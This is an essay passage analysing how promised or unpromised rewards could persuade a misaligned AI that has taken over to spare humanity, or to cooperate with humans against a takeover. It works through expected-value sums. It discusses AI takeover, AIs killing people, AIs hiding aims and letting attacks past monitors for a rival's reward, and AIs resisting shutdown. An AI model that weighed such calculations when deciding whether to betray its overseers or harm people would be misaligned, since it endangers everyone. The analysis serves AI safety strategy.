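Suppose you lose your dog and put up a poster offering £100 for its return. A stranger brings the dog back, and you pay and thank her. If she lost her job a year later, you might feel less obliged to help than if you had never offered a reward, because you have already given her what you promised. Similarly, promising AIs ten planets for sparing humanity could lead people to feel that, once they had handed over the planets, they owed the AIs nothing more out of gratitude.

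An AI that cared only about the planets loses little by this, since it had a weak claim to gratitude anyway. An AI that cared about the people it spared does lose something, because the offer gives it a selfish motive it may not have needed and makes its goodwill harder to see. It may end up with the same ten planets as an AI that had no goodwill, when it might have preferred to be among people who would look after it if something went wrong.

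The change would matter most if the promise turned out not to apply. People who see the reward as a contractual debt may find that the AI missed a condition and decide they owe it nothing. Without a contract, they might have asked what it had done for them. Forethought sees a related danger in weak commitments, which a company's employees might treat as "a license to do whatever they want within their boundaries". Its draft therefore says that the company will keep working towards a cooperative relationship with its models beyond the stated policies. A pledge to AIs that spare humanity could likewise describe the ten planets as a minimum and say that the pledge doesn't replace gratitude.

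A promise might also help keep gratitude alive. A foundation that still owed the AI a payment every century would have to explain to each new generation what the money was for.

### Counting the futures

The following invented figures show how the two kinds of reason could combine. A reason survives in a possible future if it would get the AI something above the floor, so a server that every AI receives doesn't count.

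| Reasons that survive | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| Both the promise and unpromised reasons | 40% |
| Only unpromised reasons | 20% |
| Only the promise | 15% |
| Neither | 25% |

An AI with only a promise would get an extra reward in 55% of these futures. With only unpromised reasons it would get one in 60%, and with both in 75%. The promise is slightly less reliable by itself, but adding it to the unpromised reasons adds 15 percentage points because it leads to a reward in some futures where they don't, such as the one with the strict promise-keepers.

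If the promise and the unpromised reasons survived independently, at least one would survive in 82% of futures. The figure is lower in the example because they tend to fail together, which seems realistic. People who think an AI's interests don't matter are unlikely to feel grateful to it and more likely to break a promise to it.

Suppose the promise backfires in a quarter of the futures where only unpromised reasons would have worked, because people there treat the matter as a lapsed contract and give the AI nothing. The total then falls five points to 70%, which is still ten points higher than with no promise. The AI would be worse off only if the promise backfired in more than three-quarters of those futures. The promise could also lead someone to store the AI, and if people in another 5% of futures would have been grateful but had no AI left to reward, this would raise the original 75%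 to 80%.

These percentages count every extra reward equally, whatever its size. The AI gets its ten planets if the promise survives, but if only gratitude survives, it gets whatever grateful people think suitable, which might be only a safe place to live and a public holiday.

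## Calculating whether an unpromised reward would change an AI's choice

An AI that has just seized power might spare people without being certain that anyone will reward it for doing so. A gambler will pay £1 for a one in three chance of £10, and an AI might likewise give up the Earth for a fair chance of ten planets. Even an unreliable reason to reward the AI could therefore save lives, if the reward is large and the AI thinks it is likely enough to be in a simulation.

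### What the AI stands to gain and lose

Let q be the probability the AI assigns to its world being a simulation run by a civilization friendly to humans. Let r be the chance that such a civilization rewards AIs for sparing people, G the reward, F the floor that every AI gets, and c what the AI gives up by sparing people if its world is real. G, F and c are all measured in planets.

If the world is a simulation, an AI that harms the humans gets F. An AI that spares them gets G if the simulators pay and F if they don't, so sparing them is worth an extra r × (G − F) on average. If the world is real, sparing them costs c and brings no reward. An AI that values every planet as much as the last multiplies each result by its probability, and spares the humans if

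q × r × (G − F) > (1 − q) × c

Equivalently, q must be greater than c ÷ (c + r × (G − F)). In Matolcsi's simplest case, the reward is ten planets, the cost is one, and the floor counts as zero because a server is worth almost nothing to a paperclip maximizer. The table shows how high the AI's credence must be in that case and in one where every AI gets nine planets.

| Chance that the simulators pay (r) | Reward (G) | Floor (F) | Credence needed (q) |
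|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 9% |
| 75% | 10 | 0 | 12% |
| 60% | 10 | 0 | 14% |
| 55% | 10 | 0 | 15% |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 17% |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 50% |

If the reward for sparing people is ten planets, guaranteeing the AI nine planets whatever it does weakens its incentive to spare them as much as a 90% chance that the simulators won't give the reward. In both cases, sparing people gets the AI only one more planet on average.

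An AI that agreed with Matolcsi that simulated takeovers outnumber real ones would put q above 50%, so a one in ten chance of receiving the reward would be enough to persuade it. An AI that put q at 5% would need an average extra reward of more than nineteen planets, so even a guaranteed ten wouldn't persuade it. The reliability of the reward matters most for AIs whose q is between these values.

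The AI might also lose more than one planet by sparing people. If leaving the Earth alone slowed its expansion enough that it lost five planets, a 60% chance of receiving ten would persuade it only if its credence was above 45%. Matolcsi's pledge allows for such a delay, but people who were simply grateful might not think of it.

### When a second reason makes a difference

In the invented figures used earlier to compare promises with unpromised reasons, an AI got an extra reward in 55% of possible futures with only a promise, 60% with only unpromised reasons, and 75% with both. If the reward is always ten planets, the AI needs a credence of about 15% with only the promise, 14% with only the unpromised reasons, and 12% with both.

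Adding a promise to the reasons of gratitude and desert therefore changes the choice only of an AI whose credence is between 12% and 14%. In every case, an AI with a credence of 5% kills people and one with a credence of 30% spares them.

The same 15 percentage points would matter far more to an AI that thought a reward very unlikely. If they raised its chance of being rewarded from 1% to 16%, the credence it needed would fall from 91% to 38%. The effect depends on how many times larger the chance becomes, which is 1.25 times for a rise from 60% to 75% and 16 times for a rise from 1% to 16%.

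But grateful people may give fewer than ten planets. Suppose the AI gets ten planets from the promise in 55% of futures, and one planet from gratitude in another 20% where the promise has failed. The average reward is then 5.7 planets, instead of 5.5 from the promise alone, and the AI still needs a credence of about 15%. If it had only a 60% chance of one planet from gratitude, it would need a credence of 63%. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore care much more about the promise, even though gratitude is slightly more likely to get it something.

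An AI that only wants to survive is easier to satisfy than a paperclip maximizer. Suppose that sparing humans lowers its chance of survival by one percentage point if its world is real, but raises that chance from 25% to 50% if it is in a simulation and the simulators reward it. If the chance of a reward is 60%, the AI would spare people as long as its credence that it is in a simulation is above about 6%. Even if the chance of a reward is only 10%, a credence of 29% would be enough. Gratitude also most clearly calls for keeping a benefactor in existence, so this AI has less need for a promise of a specific number of planets.

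### Rewarding an AI that only wants the reward

Simulation deterrence is meant for AIs that will spare people only if they gain by it, but most accounts of gratitude and moral worth give those AIs little or no claim to a reward. The 60% figure above was for an AI that partly cared about the people it spared. An AI that cares only about planets must estimate the chance that the simulators would reward an AI like itself out of gratitude or a sense of desert. If it puts that chance at 5%, it needs a credence of 67%.

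An AI that values the people on Earth more than a planet needs no reward to spare them, because it would lose more than it gained by killing them. But an AI that values them at six-tenths of a planet would kill them if it expected no reward, since sparing them would leave it four-tenths of a planet worse off. A 30% chance of ten planets would persuade it to spare them at a credence of 12%. Reasons to give an unpromised reward are most useful for AIs of this kind.

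A purely selfish AI could try to qualify by making itself care about people when it rewrites its own code, which it has to do anyway. Humans would benefit, since an AI that cared about them might do more for them than the scheme requires. But the simulators, who have a complete record, would know that the AI had acquired its goodwill to get the planets. If its world was real, a paperclip maximizer that made this change would also end up with fewer paperclips, because it would go on to spend resources on people.

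The civilization could avoid the problem by rewarding the act regardless of motive. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes this, and David Miller's view of desert would allow it.

Maritime law works in roughly this way. A crew that rescues another ship or its cargo can claim payment even if nobody agreed to it beforehand and the crew acted for the money. Courts set the payments partly to encourage other rescues. But a crew whose own fault put the ship in danger can lose some or all of its payment, and under the international salvage convention the people whose lives it saves owe it no payment. Seneca would have approved of both exceptions, and both apply to an AI that seizes power and then spares everyone, because it created the danger and what it saved was lives.

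Salvage crews can also look up the law before they set out, so they rely on a published rule. An AI with no rule to look up would have to guess whether a later civilization would ignore its motives. If it put the chance of that at one in ten, it would need a credence of 50%.

A civilization could instead reward AIs because of what a policy of rewarding them achieves. If AIs expect civilizations like this one to reward even selfish sparing, some real AIs will spare real people. This reason doesn't require goodwill from the AI, but it is distinct from gratitude, desert and concern for the AI's welfare. One difficulty is that the AI has already made its choice by the time the simulators decide whether to reward it.

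According to causal decision theory, you should judge an act only by what it causes. Handing over ten planets doesn't cause anyone in another world to be spared, so a civilization that followed this theory and cared only about deterrence would keep the planets. Gratitude and desert are still reasons to hand them over, because both depend on what the AI has already done, whether or not the reward has any further effect.

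The civilization may take advice from AIs, and their training could affect that advice. Redwood Research argued in March 2026 that AIs trained in the usual way to seek reward would probably behave as causal decision theory recommends and break commitments that weren't binding. In a related experiment, reported in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on games in which it and a copy of itself each chose whether to cooperate. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because the model's choice can't cause its copy's choice. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to think that causal decision theory was correct, even when the questions were abstract. An adviser with that view might tell the civilization that giving up planets for the sake of deterrence would be a waste.

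The simplest solution is to let a promise cover the AIs that gratitude leaves out. A promise can offer ten planets to any AI that spares people, including one that does it only for the planets. With a 55% chance that people keep the promise, a purely selfish AI needs a credence of 15%. Reasons to reward AIs without a promise hardly lower that figure, because the people who would have given a reward out of gratitude wouldn't be grateful to this AI. If Wei Dai is right that later people probably won't feel bound, and the chance is 10%, the AI needs a credence of 50% and has little other reason to expect a reward.

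### Predicting what grateful people would pay

An AI that relies on gratitude has to guess what it will get. If it values every planet equally, only the average reward it expects affects its choice. Suppose it thinks grateful simulators are equally likely to give it nothing, one planet or twenty. The average is seven, so it would spare people if it thought there was more than a one in eight chance that it was in a simulation.

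An AI would have more trouble deciding if it didn't know what people would later reward. They might reward only AIs that never took over, or only those that handed back power. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that seizing power has already disqualified it, its estimated chance of a reward halves.

Matolcsi thinks an AI could work out well enough what simulators want. During training it learned to predict which actions would win human approval, and he calls guessing the simulators' wishes a similar problem that is "not even super hard". He admits it is harder than the training task, because the AI has never dealt with the simulators. To help, he lists what he would reward, and he doesn't ask the AI to design the best possible world for people.

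His list makes the AI's task easier, but it is part of his pledge. An AI that relied on gratitude alone would have to read the philosophers instead, and Smilansky disagrees with nearly all the others about whether restraint earns any thanks. The AI also couldn't learn from thousands of attempts with feedback on each, as a model can in training, because an AI that has seized the world makes this choice only once.

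The AI must bind itself early, so it can't wait until it is better at predicting people. It has to judge the moral views of a distant civilization while it is still fairly limited. At that stage, a short list of conditions is much more useful to it than a long argument about what people owe each other.

### Simulations run by AIs that won

The calculation has so far treated every world that isn't a friendly simulation as real. Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations to reward AIs that killed humans, which would cancel some or all of the incentive to spare humanity.

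Suppose an AI would give up one planet by sparing people in the real world, but friendly simulators might reward it with ten planets for doing so. It puts the chance of a friendly simulation at 20%, and the chance that friendly simulators would give the reward at 60%. On average, sparing people gains it 1.2 planets and loses it 0.8, so it spares them. Now suppose it also sees a 5% chance that a hostile AI is simulating it and will certainly give it ten planets for killing them. The chance that its world is real falls to 75%. By sparing people, it now gives up an average of 0.75 planets from the real world and 0.5 from the hostile simulation, or 1.25 in total, so it kills them. If the friendly simulators had promised the reward and also had other reasons to give it, and the chance of receiving it were 75%, sparing people would gain the AI 1.5 planets on average, and it would spare them.

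Small chances of a hostile simulation can therefore matter, but it isn't obvious why a victorious AI would run one. If a paperclip maximizer persuades another paperclip maximizer not to spare people, the two gain one planet's worth of paperclips, which isn't worth ten planets. If it persuades an AI that wants gold obelisks, it gains nothing. Humans can reasonably offer ten planets because they care far more about the people on Earth than about the space the Earth takes up.

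A victorious AI has a stronger reason to reward AIs that help others like it win. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), whoever ends up in power, whether developers, human rivals or hostile AIs, will probably spend at least some resources on rewarding AIs for past behaviour, because doing so takes so few. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some AIs might work towards a takeover because they expect a later AI to reward them for it. It also mentions Carlsmith's suggestion that an AI might believe a victorious AI was already simulating it to encourage it to help. Such rewards give AIs a reason to help with a takeover, but not necessarily to kill everyone afterwards.

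Matolcsi thinks a civilization that shares human goals has at least as much reason as an unaligned AI to simulate Earth at this point in its history, and probably more. He concludes that a simulated AI should consider the probability that its simulators are friendly to be at least as high as humanity's chance of winning. That is reassuring if humanity has an even chance. But if the chance is one in twenty, there could be up to nineteen unfriendly simulations for every friendly one, and the AI would need to believe that most of the unfriendly simulators weren't rewarding AIs for killing humans.

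### Rewards that nobody decides on until later

A waiter may serve a customer well in the hope of a tip that the customer hasn't yet decided to leave. So a reward that people decide on afterwards can affect someone's choice, as long as that person expects it. Even an AI that follows causal decision theory could respond this way, because if it is in a simulation, sparing people will cause the simulators to reward it. But the waiter relies on a familiar custom and has received tips before, whereas no AI has ever been given a planet as a reward.

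A reward-seeker is an AI that wants a high score from the process that trains it. People usually assume that it responds only to the scores its developers give it. In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, published in February 2026, Mallen of Redwood Research asked whether others could influence it from a distance, by rewarding its actions long afterwards or by promising to run many simulated copies of it with different incentives.

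Training gives an AI little practice at pursuing distant rewards, because the scores that shape its thinking arrive soon after it acts. But Mallen suggests that an AI might follow distant incentives once the immediate ones are weak, and that people offering distant incentives would try to keep them from conflicting with the immediate ones. Once an AI has seized power, its developers no longer control its score, so immediate incentives compete less with any reward a later civilization might offer.

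Mallen thinks it would probably be bad for developers if AIs responded to distant incentives. Developers have fairly tight control over the scores they give an AI, but they can't stop a hostile country from claiming that it will reward the AI later for betraying them. An AI that responded to such claims might hide its real aims and let through attacks it was supposed to watch for, even if nothing had gone wrong in its training.

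*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests training AIs to respond only to incentives from their developers. If this worked perfectly, the AIs would ignore a rival's offers, but they would also ignore the prospect of a reward from a grateful civilization. The training could still be worthwhile, because such an AI would be less likely to join a takeover. But if it took over anyway, it would have one less reason to leave people alive.

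Researchers could test how much beliefs about distant rewards affect an AI's choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing whether a model does what it believes will earn a reward, by giving it contrasting beliefs about what does. Researchers could similarly teach one copy of a model that later civilizations usually reward AIs that hold back, and another that they usually forget. If both copies behaved the same way, it would matter much less whether the reward was promised or owed out of gratitude.

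### An AI that declines to help

An AI that refuses to join a takeover has a different choice to make. It may know that it is in the real world, and it usually can't take over by itself, but its help might make the difference. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives a separate inequality for this AI, which should cooperate with humans if

value of compensation × chance that humans win > (value of an AI takeover − value of compensation) × chance that its betrayal makes humans lose

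The left side is what the AI loses by betraying humans who would have won anyway. The right side is what it gains when its betrayal decides the outcome. The inequality is exact only if the chance that humans win is the chance that they win even if the AI betrays them.

Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the AI and the compensation is worth 5. Humans have a 60% chance of winning if the AI betrays them and a 62% chance if it cooperates. By cooperating, the AI gains an expected 0.60 × 5 = 3 from cases where humans would win either way, and loses an expected 0.02 × (100 − 5) = 1.9 from cases where its betrayal would have made the takeover succeed. The gain is larger than the loss, so it cooperates.

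This assumes that humans will certainly pay. If the chance is only 60%, the compensation is worth 3 on average. The left side falls to 1.8 and the right side rises slightly to 1.94, so the AI helps the takeover. At 75%, the left side is 2.25 and the right side about 1.93, so the AI cooperates again. If adding a promise to the unpromised reasons raised the chance from 60% to 75%, it would change this AI's choice, because the chance it needs, about 65%, happens to fall between the two. The same increase hardly mattered to most of the AIs deciding whether to spare a conquered planet.

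Other AIs might also offer the AI something for helping them. The memo multiplies the value of this offer by the chance that humans lose and adds the result to the right side of the inequality. In the example, an offer worth 1 would add 0.4, which is enough to make betrayal the AI's better choice again, even with a 75% chance that humans would reward it.

The memo gives several reasons why an AI of roughly human ability might trust humans more than the AIs that come after it. Such an AI can read what people have promised and observe how they make decisions, but it knows almost nothing about which later AI will end up in power. That later AI may not value keeping promises or compensating others for their work, and it hasn't promised anything. The memo's case is weaker for AIs well above human level that could take over by working together, because they might understand each other's decisions,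 talk in secret, and change their own code to prove that they will keep a bargain.

Developers could also make a takeover less attractive. The memo suggests giving successive generations of AIs different initial goals, at least where this is easy, so that an AI has less reason to want its successors to win. If this cut the value of a takeover from 100 to 50, the right side of the example would fall to 0.94. The AI would then cooperate even if it had only a 60% chance of being rewarded.

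The reward should include preserving the AI. Saklakov (2026) modelled an AI that humans might shut down, and found that a misaligned one would try to avoid shutdown almost whatever its goals were. An AI that expects humans to delete it after it helps them may doubt that it will receive any reward, however grateful they are.

An AI with modest wants would have much more reason to cooperate. The memo describes hypothetical AIs that a trillion dollars would satisfy completely, a tiny sum for a civilization spread across the galaxies. Compensation could then be worth as much to the AI as a takeover. With the other figures unchanged and no rival offer, this AI would cooperate if it saw more than about a 3% chance that humans would pay.
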